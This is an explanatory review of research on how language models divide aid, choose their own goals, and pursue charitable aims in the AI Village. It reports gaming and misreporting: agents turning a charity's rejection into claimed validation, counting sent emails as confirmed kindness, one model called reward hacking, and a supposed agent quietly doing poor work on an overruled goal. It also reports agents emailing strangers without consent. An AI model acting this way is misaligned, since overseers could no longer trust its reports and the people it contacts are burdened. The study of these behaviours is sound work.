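Dividing aid is closer to what a charity's agent would do. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models 600 written appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand to resemble real ones on the fundraising site GoFundMe. The names suggested the person's race and gender, and each story came in five versions. In one set, for example, the person has fallen behind on rent:

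- for no stated reason;
- after a layoff;
- after quitting to look for better work;
- after losing a job through drinking;
- after losing a job through drinking, with treatment since then and more than 30 days sober.

The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

The cause of people's need greatly affected how much money they received. People whose trouble came from outside received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves through an ordinary choice. Those who had made an ordinary choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who had taken steps to recover received $795 more than those who had not. This pattern held across models and all three tasks.

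Nobody had told the models to consider fault. An instruction to reduce suffering doesn't mention it, and on a simple count of suffering an eviction is just as bad for someone who drinks. Rent money may do more lasting good for a person who is already in treatment, which could explain part of the result. That explanation works less well for the gap between the person who was laid off and the person who quit, since both need the same rent. Surveys find that people in Western countries also judge claimants by how much they are to blame, so the models probably learned the rule from human writing. Lukk did not ask people to divide money among these appeals, so it is unclear whether the models were harsher than people would have been.

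Race and gender mattered much less, and the direction of the effect depended on the task. When models rated one appeal at a time, they scored Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants slightly behind white ones. An auditor using only one of these tasks could have reported a bias in either direction from the same 14 models.

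The models also treated racial groups more equally when the comparison was obvious. When the appeals were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. Lukk then varied the stories along with the names, which hid the purpose of the test, and the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of cases. Some unequal splitting is reasonable when the stories differ, but the design let Lukk separate the effect of the names. The average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

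The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias, or it may have resembled examples from their training. Either way, as with GPT-4o's "No preference" answers, models treat people equally when a question is plainly about equal treatment, and somewhat less equally when the same comparison is part of an ordinary task. An agent may therefore tell a charity worker that it values everyone equally, then treat people somewhat less equally when it makes budget decisions.

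### Comparing models with people on fair shares

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models' answers with human answers from an earlier experiment, in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of goods. They gave the models the same questions in the same order. In a typical question, the participant is one of four pirates sharing ten items. The whole treasure is worth $236 to them, and they receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73. They must say whether that share is acceptable.

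Economists have several tests for this. A share is proportional if it is worth at least an equal fraction of the total, here a quarter of $236, or $59. The pirate's $73 share meets this test. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This test is stricter, because another pirate's items might be worth $90 to this one. When items can't be split, there may be no division that passes either test, so economists also use weaker versions. One allows envy as long as removing a single item from the other person's share would end it.

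Models and people ranked these standards in much the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top, but the models were far stricter about divisions that met only the lower standards. In a set of divisions that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards, when participants could see only their own share, people accepted 80% and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33%. When participants could see everyone's share, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra only 19%, apparently because it could now see shares it would have preferred.

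Individual answers from the seven main models matched those of the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time. People disagree with one another on these questions, so no model could have matched all of them. Each model's most common answer matched the most common human answer 60% to 82% of the time. More advanced reasoning did not improve agreement, and Phi-4, one of the smallest models, came closest to people on both measures.

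In one version, participants knew how much the others valued each share and could offer to swap. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

That finding may not apply to an agent that distributes aid, because the models were playing a pirate with a share of their own, and such an agent has no share to protect. Han and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in which models divided goods among other people and found envy-free divisions about as well as people do, or better. People were also reluctant to make swaps that help both sides, and the models did better on that point by almost any standard.

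The strictness is harder to defend. Suppose an agent has to place three food banks in five villages. No arrangement will fully satisfy everyone, and an agent that insisted on an envy-free plan could reject one that all five villages would have accepted. It might also switch to a goal that does less good but whose benefits are easier to share equally.

Models also changed the standard they applied depending on the question. Han and colleagues used another model to label the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the three mostly checked whether it was proportional or envy-free. When asked whether to keep the share or swap it, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees made little difference. Khan and colleagues found that models were sensitive to the order of the answers,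 whereas here the questions themselves had different meanings. An agent's standard of fairness may therefore depend on whether it is asked for a fair plan or the best plan, even if both requests serve the same broad aim.

Training on the human answers did not fix this. Phi-4 learned to give the most common human answer on some questions but got no better at telling fair divisions from unfair ones. Another model became much worse on the questions about swaps. The researchers suspect that there is too little existing data from human participants.

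### Do people trust a model's moral judgement?

A model's moral judgement may still be good in everyday cases. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. This supports those in the earlier dispute who think models have already learned what people value, because a system that misunderstood ordinary morality would be unlikely to do so well against a professional.

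The study measured how advice reads, not how it turns out. A letter to a columnist also describes a particular problem and the people involved, while "make the world better" requires the model to find the problem itself. The result is a good reason to let a model help someone think through a choice, but a weaker one to let it decide how to spend their money.

In another encouraging result, Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models placed a lower value on outcomes in which an AI gains power through physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. A charity worker would want an agent to place a low value on such outcomes, whatever its other goals.

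### If a model disagrees with the goal it is given

A model's standard could also affect how well it works towards a goal that someone else has chosen, if the model ranks that goal below another. The experiments above don't test this, because they only record which option a model picks.

Suppose an agent wants to fund Project C, but the charity worker overrules it and tells it to work on Project A. If the agent still thinks the hens matter more, it could say so, or it could accept the instruction and do the work badly. Objecting openly would at least start a conversation. If the agent did poor work without saying why, the charity worker would see only a disappointing result and might conclude that Project A was a bad idea.

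## Which goals models produce when free to choose

Agents that can work on anything often pick something ordinary. In the experiments below, agents without an assigned task wrote to-do apps, brewed the same potion repeatedly, and compiled histories of their own projects. Researchers told most of them to do as they liked rather than to do good, so the results mainly show what models do by default when their instructions rule out very little.

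### Goals as samples

A language model writes a goal the way it writes any other text: it repeatedly gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one. The goal is therefore a sample from a probability distribution over all the goals the model could have written. Training shapes these probabilities, and the prompt and the agent's notes shift them. Training has the most influence when the prompt and notes contain little.

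*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which Ou gave agents an empty computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. Anthropic's Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app, a standard first project in programming tutorials. Ou restarted from scratch several times, and although Claude sometimes used a different programming language, neither model changed its project. Ou calls such a choice less a decision than "a sample drawn from the prior", meaning the expectations a model brings from training.

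As Ou points out, the Game of Life is not the most common tutorial project, so the goal a model is most likely to choose is not necessarily the one a person is most likely to choose. Post-training may have shifted Claude towards the Game of Life.

A typical goal can still be good. A model may suggest a food bank to a charity worker because people have often written about food banks that worked. But other people are probably already pursuing a typical goal, and $2,000 may do more good on a problem they have overlooked.

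Entropy measures how widely a set of choices is spread. If option *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

It is zero when the same option always comes up, and reaches its maximum of ln *n* when *n* options are equally likely. Suppose that 100 people each choose one of the four projects from earlier, and that 40 choose A, 30 choose B, 10 choose C and 20 choose D. Then

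*H* = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.28,

which is close to the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. If a model chose A in 97 runs out of 100 and each of the others once, its entropy would be only 0.17. Raising *e* to the power of *H* gives the number of equally likely options with the same entropy, which is 3.6 for these people and 1.2 for the model.

A group's choices can vary even when each member always makes the same choice. If four people each always choose the same project, but no two people choose the same one, each person's choices have an entropy of zero and their pooled choices have an entropy of ln 4. In general, the entropy of a group's pooled choices is the average entropy of its members plus an amount that reflects how much the members differ. Asking one model the same question many times leaves out this second amount, because every answer comes from the same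 distribution. A charity worker who collects ten proposals from ten fresh chats with one model therefore misses the variety that differences among ten advisers would add.

### Calculators and palindrome checkers

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters. If the user gave the agent no task, it had to propose one before doing anything else. It could list, read and write files, including a file of notes that carried over between runs.

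Over several runs without a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. These are common exercises in the text such models learn from. The agent solved its own tasks very well, but it often failed at vague tasks from a user because it gave up early or didn't explore enough. Success at self-chosen tasks is weak evidence of ability when the agent chooses tasks it finds easy.

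The agent's notes strongly affected what it proposed. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task again in the next run. The tasks varied most when the instructions encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. When users asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. If a charity worker told such an agent to stop phoning people at dinner time, it might comply once and then start again.

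Nachkov and colleagues report these observations without counts. They suspect that Qwen3-4B was never trained to generate tasks, and they expect that training could make it better at this. The model is also far weaker than those that now run long projects.

### Projects or philosophy

Larger models produced more ambitious goals in the experiment reported in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It also said that the agent's last message in each cycle would be carried into the next as a private note to itself. The agent could save memories and write to a human operator, who replied briefly.

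Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set up a project and worked through it. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning signals as well as attractive ones. It wrote code to test the algorithm but had no way to run it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of these agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

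The pattern depended largely on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 produced all three patterns. Someone who gives two models the same open instruction could therefore get different kinds of goal.

Some of this consistency may come from the temperature setting, which controls how strongly the software favours more likely words. At temperature *T*, each word's chance becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its chance at a temperature of 1. Suppose a single early word sends a run towards either philosophy or a project, and the word leading to philosophy has a 60% chance at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the setting Szeider used for Claude Opus 4.1, that word's chance rises to 88%, and the chance that three runs all go the same way rises from 28% to 69%.

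The set-up also favoured thinking over doing. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", and the agent could not run code or contact anyone except the operator. It had only its own memory to examine, which made that memory an obvious subject.

Afterwards, Szeider had every model rate all 18 histories for conscious experience on a ten-point scale, from none to a fully human level. Each history was presented as if the model rating it had written it. GPT-5 gave its own histories the lowest score, 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average of 7.3. Grok 4 also gave its own histories 1, but gave Claude Sonnet 4's an average of 9.3. If a second model judges an agent's work, the verdict could depend heavily on which model it is, although these ratings did not cover whether the goals were worthwhile.

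### The potion experiment

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with people's under controlled conditions, using a game that 175 people had already played. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions. Each potion has one correct recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, which the player has to find by trial and error.

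The game assigns the potions for the first 12 turns, which are practice. On each of the next 144 turns, the player freely chooses a potion, picks the ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. The player then takes a surprise test, which involves brewing all six potions without feedback, plus two new ones whose recipes follow from the others.

Five models each played a text version 50 times, with all earlier turns in the prompt. Four were general-purpose. Researchers trained the fifth, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people. The figures below are averages, and the test scores cover only the six original potions.

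| Player | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous potion | Entropy of choices | Correct on free turns | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

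Entropy here measures variety within a single game. People's entropy is close to the maximum for six potions, which is ln 6, or 1.79, so they spread their choices almost evenly. GPT-5's entropy of 0.12 is equivalent to choosing evenly among only 1.1 potions.

GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one easy potion and kept brewing it. Its success rate on the free turns was more than twice that of people, but it typically scored 17% on the test, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 32B did much the same. Molinaro and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, exploiting a known way to get positive feedback. That judgment may be too harsh, because the prompt never mentioned a test or asked the model to learn every recipe. But nobody told the human players about the test or paid them to learn the recipes either, and they generally explored anyway. An agent with GPT-5's habit might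 keep making phone calls because they succeed, and never find out whether visits would help more.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself without succeeding. In all 50 games, it chose the first potion on the list most often, and in a typical game it never found a correct recipe on the free turns. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, so trying each one once would have been enough to find a correct one. Centaur also favoured potions near the top of the list, while Qwen3 32B favoured those near the bottom and GPT-5 showed no clear bias. If an agent lists several charitable projects and then picks one, the order of the list might affect its choice.

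Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, and by the time it was tested it knew almost every recipe. Its scores varied less from game to game than people's, partly because they were so close to perfect. The other models' limitations are therefore not common to all language models. But no model, including Centaur, matched people in every respect.

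Reasoning step by step before each choice made little difference to GPT-5's goals. Its success rate rose to 99%, and its entropy fell to 0.04, so it repeated itself even more. Qwen3 32B's choices became more varied, with an entropy of 0.73, but were still far less varied than people's. Molinaro and colleagues also told some models to act as university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5's choices hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became less repetitive than the real participants.

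The results also held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or the names with invented words, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned more recipes in the acrobatics version. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played on a copy of the original website, as people had. It chose easy potions 93% of the time and tended to repeat potions and ingredients even when they didn't work.

In a second game, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal and lost their progress if they switched to another. People often persist with an animal after a better one becomes available. GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, once in each. Centaur switched too soon, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as people. Supervisors can't assume that an agent will drop a goal when a better one appears.

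These findings also bear on systems such as OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model helps choose interesting new tasks for a learning agent. The theory is that the model has learned from people's writing what they find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues note that researchers had not tested this theory by directly comparing how models and people choose goals over time. The potion game doesn't refute it, since a model might recognise an interesting task in a list and still keep making the same potion when free to choose. But even a model that knew exactly what interests people could choose tasks that help no one.

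### AI Village's free weeks

Since April 2025, the charity AI Digest has run the AI Village, where agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and each agent has its own computer with internet access. In *How the AI Village works*, AI Digest's founder, Adam Binksmith, writes that in mid-2026 there were more than 15 agents, running for four hours every weekday. Each agent keeps notes on what it needs to remember and condenses them when they grow too long. Staff usually set a new goal each Monday and send only a few messages after that. Some goals are charitable, such as reducing poverty, and in some weeks the agents choose their own goals.

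The public accounts of these weeks are limited evidence. Language models write the summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes. AI Village describes events there as "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. Usually only one copy of each model takes part, with one set of notes, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from something that happened to that agent earlier.

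In October 2025, Binksmith let the agents choose any goal that didn't involve making documents or spreadsheets or reporting supposed computer bugs, since they had been doing a lot of all three. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records varied projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled a news digest, and o3 tried to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Claude Opus 4.1 surveyed online learning sites, but by the third day it was writing an AI ethics framework and a retrospective of the village's first 190 days, despite the ban on documents.

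The December 2025 invitation had no such ban, and more of the work was about the agents themselves. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of village activity, and agents completed an 11,000-word protocol for managing their memory. Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded with people and other Claude agents about AI consciousness. Two Gemini agents began the week by cataloguing computer faults under names such as "The Toast Blockade", but changed course after Binksmith told them that most of these were their own mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on emptying their inboxes, which Binksmith had suggested as a side task.

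By February 2026 the agents had far more history to write about. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a digital time capsule, an operations handbook that grew to 46 sections, a map of which agents had worked together, and a timeline of the village with 487 events. A newly arrived agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 52 essays on the problems of groups of AI agents. A few projects were meant for outsiders, including a toolkit for organising park clean-ups and a program that checks calendar files. A second summary, in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, says the village had spent two days "building its own museum".

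Some of this work was useful to the agents. While building the handbook site, they discovered that they could publish websites without an administrator, after believing for weeks that they needed one. But a better index of the village's history was probably not among the most valuable things a dozen capable agents could have produced.

The sampling account plausibly explains this. An agent's prompt contains its own notes and recent messages from other agents, most of which are about the village, and this makes goals about the village more likely. The February invitation also announced that the longest-serving agent was about to retire, which prompted farewell messages and a project to preserve its knowledge. The invitation urged the agents to keep working rather than wait or monitor, and they could always write more about themselves. AI Digest had also told them not to send people unsolicited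 messages, after earlier agents had emailed false claims to charities. That rule was sensible, but it made projects involving other people harder to start.

The summaries are unreliable on details. Both say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in one day, but that total includes 24 from the day before, which both summaries also mention. The second summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote, later gives the correct figure of 28.

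### Thirteen agents on an island

Agents without a shared past to document showed more variety. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran for 30 hours, starting with the message "Begin", and the software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost everything except the files it had written.

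The agents built towers, climbed hills, and tested the island's physics. One spelled its name in cubes and later bowled with the rock. Another drew figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, in 25 consecutive sessions, and checked a list of its earlier figures to avoid repeating one. It was the only agent that never stood on a platform, and it never noted down how to jump onto one.

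All 13 agents used the same model and started from the same point, so the differences must have come from chance and from what each agent wrote down. An early discovery goes into the notes, which then influence the agent's next choice. A good list helped these agents avoid the repetition that missing notes led to in Nachkov's agent.

These agents had some direction, however. A file in each one's workspace described it as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning, which comes close to telling it to look for new activities. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but none of the activities above come from them.

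Though the activities had no outside purpose, the agents learned from them. When the researchers later asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average, while new agents placed 3.5. Six agents discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers had not known. This is a reason to let an agent explore before it commits to a goal, since it may find options that nobody would have listed.

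Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note. If a charity's agent wrote down after one bad afternoon that older people don't answer the phone, it could avoid phone projects for months.

One episode gives more encouraging evidence about self-assessment. An agent had celebrated a record of 50 juggling catches, then checked the timing and found that the cube had never really been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to check, but it also had nothing to gain from a false record.

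### Free agents in public-service settings

*Read and Ignore* (2026) comes closer to a charity's situation than the island, where there was nobody to help. It tested ten models in public-service scenarios that came with files of records. In the open-ended versions, where agents had no set task, the agent was idle in 80.3% of runs and produced something or set itself a task in only 18.7%. The agents did read the records in 96.9% of runs, though, and they spent more than a quarter of all their turns rereading files.

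The agent said it needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended runs in these scenarios, compared with 1.2% in an empty test environment with no scenario. Waiting may have been the right response, because an agent that starts unrequested projects with public records could do real damage. But if a model waits for instructions when the work looks real, giving it freedom will not be enough to make it find good things to do.

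Naming the material but leaving the task open made little difference for most models. Explicitly asking for a summary had a larger effect, and 86.0% of those runs produced something. But only 50.0% of them read the records, so many agents summarised files they had never opened.

The instruction "make the world better" requires action but doesn't name a task, so these results can't show how many of the agents would have started work if they had received it. The instruction would also change which goals they considered, since few models would respond by writing a palindrome checker. A preference for familiar or easy projects could still affect which good cause they chose.

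## How agents turn a broad good aim into something they can count

Agents in the AI Village have worked on charitable aims several times. In the four cases below, staff at AI Digest set the broad aim, and the agents decided how to pursue it and how to measure their progress.

AI Digest's model-written histories of these goals, like those of the free weeks, may contain errors. The messages staff sent to start each goal, outsiders' accounts, and the staff's own reviews are stronger evidence.

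| Case | What staff asked for | What the agents chose to do | What they counted | What reached anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, April 2025 | Choose a charity and raise money for it | Raise money for two global health charities | Dollars | $1,984 |
| Poverty, October 2025 | Reduce global poverty | Build a website that checks who qualifies for benefits | Working pages and organisations emailed | No users |
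| Kindness, December 2025 | Do acts of kindness and confirm that each was welcome | Mostly, send thank-you emails | Emails sent | One warm reply and several complaints |
| Suffering, June 2026 | Reduce global suffering | Publish first-aid guides | Guides and features finished | Almost no measured readers |

### Money for two charities

On April 2, 2025, staff asked four agents to "collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". This instruction already contained a target, so the agents' main decision was which charity to support. They picked Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children in sub-Saharan Africa, and also raised money for the Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive malaria drugs.

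The campaign relied on existing research to make the case for these charities. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, recommends both. The appeal puts the cost of vitamin A at about $1 per child per year, and the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention at about $3,500. By May 9, Helen Keller International had received $1,481 from 17 supporters and the Malaria Consortium $503 from nine. The total was 28.3% of the $7,000 the campaign had hoped to raise. By the appeal's estimates, these donations would supply nearly 1,500 children with vitamin A for a year and cover about a seventh of the cost of saving one life from malaria.

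The appeal mistakenly tells donors that $100 protects about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. At $1 each, it would protect 100. The appeal seems to have mixed up the two charities, because $100 buys about 67 malaria treatments at its stated price of $1.50 each.

Money worked fairly well as a target. JustGiving, a donation website, counted the donations, so the total could rise only when somebody gave. Two well-studied charities then used the donations to provide treatment, which the agents could not have done themselves. The total overstates what the agents achieved, since some donors might have given to a similar charity anyway. People could also write in the group chat at that time, and they both helped and distracted the agents. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky, a member of AI Digest's staff, writes that the agents spent much of their time on documents and progress trackers until staff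 urged them to do something else.

Staff repeated the exercise in April 2026 with more capable agents and a chat closed to the public. This time the agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, because viewers had been the main source of donations. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, a Claude Opus model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

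The agents also gave weaker reasons for choosing the charity. In a forum post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) called emergency medical care in conflict zones one of the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis" (EA stands for effective altruism), but named no analysis and gave no cost per patient. The agents misjudged their progress, too. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, they thought the previous year's total was $232, a figure from a single fundraising page, and celebrated beating it until staff told them the real total.

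### A benefits checker that nobody used

The next case began on October 20, 2025, with the message "Reduce global poverty as much as you can", which didn't specify a country or a measure. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents began with research and soon settled on a benefits screener, a website where people enter their circumstances and learn which government programmes might help them. Claude Opus 4.1 made a working version that covered at least 15 programmes in six countries.

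This was a reasonable idea, because some people miss out on benefits they could claim. It suits the poorest people less well, since many have no internet access or live where there is little to claim. A simpler option was to run another fundraiser and send a few hundred dollars to people in poverty, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had raised most of the money in the April campaign, was still in the group. The organisations the agents later emailed about their website included GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

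The agents spent most of the two weeks getting pages online. One agent warned that o3's automatic test might confirm only that the server had answered, not that the page had the right text. The agents then prepared a Reddit campaign, but Reddit blocked their connection, so they turned to email. They contacted more than 50 organisations and followed up the next day with messages that stressed a deadline of "TODAY ONLY". They spent the last day trying, without success, to add two missing spaces to a configuration file.

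The number of organisations contacted was a poor measure even of outreach. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a staff review from November 2025, found that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while working on this goal and a later one, creating a popular puzzle game. The agents made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

The only outside feedback the agents received on their eligibility screener was negative, but they recorded it as a success. Heifer International, a charity that works on hunger and poverty, sent two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes a later email claiming that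 Heifer's teams were using the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the "social proof" in its notes, and still wrote that Heifer had validated the tool. The staff review found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning.

### From confirmed kindness to confirmed sending

The kindness goal is the clearest of the four cases because staff specified what would count. In a message of December 22, 2025, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness "and as wonderful" as they could by the end of the week. They also told the agents to help a variety of people and to get "confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count".

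The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to software developers, teachers and other people whose work they admired. They also developed a checking procedure called Law M. The programmer Simon Willison recovered a log of how it worked. As Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, shows, on Christmas Day Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. After sending the email, it ticked off four things:

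- it had clicked "Send";
- the notice "Message sent" had appeared;
- the number of emails in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59;
- the new email was at the top of the folder.

The agent then marked the act "COMPLETE" and started looking for its next recipient. All four checks concerned the agent's own mailbox, so they would have given the same result whether Pike was delighted, was furious or never opened the email.

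The procedure was thorough and addressed a real problem, because agents had often reported doing things they hadn't done. But staff had asked for evidence about the recipient. That evidence depends on someone else and may take days to arrive, or never arrive, whereas a Sent folder updates within seconds. An agent with five days to do as many acts as possible can count far more of them by using the folder. Some of the emails also made the required evidence less likely. Willison reproduces one from GPT-5.2 to the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills, with "no reply needed" in its subject line.

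Staff were partly responsible for the result because they had asked for as many acts as possible. The agents followed that part of the instruction but dropped the condition attached to it.

AI Digest reports a tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive response, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. Under the staff's rule, the score is therefore one instead of 157. Both numbers are approximate, because AI Digest's history also refers to "hundreds" of emails and other recipients may have been pleased but not replied. AI Village adds that some agents did kinder things when asked, such as answering viewers' messages and giving technical support.

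Several recipients objected. Dan Abramov, a software developer, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to tell the other agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied with one word, "Stop." Pike attacked the email on social media, objecting to the environmental and social harm of AI and to being thanked for simple software by a machine he considered the opposite of simple. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, describes Pike as a known sceptic about language models, and so unlikely to welcome an email from one. The agent had listed Pike's inventions and books in detail, but it needed evidence that he would want to hear from it.

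### Willison's criticism and the organisers' reply

Willison thought the staff's November review had missed the point by focusing on errors in the agents' emails. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them write to strangers "without any human review". He believed only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to signing the emails with the model's name, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no role in running the project.

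Binksmith replied that agents need contact with the real world so that people can learn how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the emails to have wasted very little of anyone's time. But he accepted that staff should probably have acted sooner, when the agents began writing to organisations while working on the poverty goal. Hawking quotes his broader defence that watching how agents approach open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

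Binksmith is probably right about the time, since deleting an unwanted email takes a few seconds. But that doesn't answer Willison's complaint, which was about who makes the decision. In addition, the benefits of the experiment go to people who study AI, and the recipients had not agreed to take part.

Staff had already told the agents on December 26 not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. Later that day, they extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Willison first thought it would be better to take away the agents' email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open another account elsewhere, so some of the protection had to come from instructions.

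The agents stopped at once. GPT-5.1 wrote that "kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile", which describes well what had gone wrong. The agents spent much of their last day on a field guide to consent-based kindness, and built a form for people to ask for help. Staff hadn't approved the form by the time the goal ended.

Since April 2026, agents have had to ask staff before contacting strangers. Binksmith writes that staff approve a message if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it at all.

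### Fourteen first-aid guides

On June 15, 2026, staff sent the most ambitious of the four instructions, "Reduce global suffering as much as you can!", and a team of the most capable models took it on. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposed a free collection of first-aid guides, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a first version online eleven minutes after work began that day. By the end of the week, the collection covered 14 topics, including choking, strokes, burns and drug overdoses. The guides cited their sources, worked offline and had a 40-page printable version.

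These features make sense for someone in an emergency. But health organisations already publish first-aid advice, so a new site adds value only if it reaches people the existing sites don't, or helps people more than those sites do. The team had only eleven minutes, which left little time to compare the idea with others. It got the site listed on Bing and added a search box and a dark colour scheme.

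Partway through the goal, Binksmith asked the agents to reassess every hour whether their approach was working. They replied that measured reach was about zero. AI Digest reports that every agent gave this answer, although the same history records that one of them, Claude Fable 5, posted nothing all week. Even so, the reply was much better than the claims about Heifer eight months earlier. The agents distinguished the pages they had finished from the people they had helped and reported the discouraging number plainly, but they still spent the week on the site.

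Kimi K2.6 proposed publishing draft translations into Spanish, French and Hindi to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the files and found that each line was the original English with a label such as "[ES]" in front of it. It objected that publishing them "wouldn't add 2.4B reach" and that pages wrongly labelled as translations could mislead someone in an emergency, so the team did not publish them. Even good translations would not have reached 2.4 billion people, since that figure can only be the number who might be able to read them.

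### Access, skill and the choice of goal

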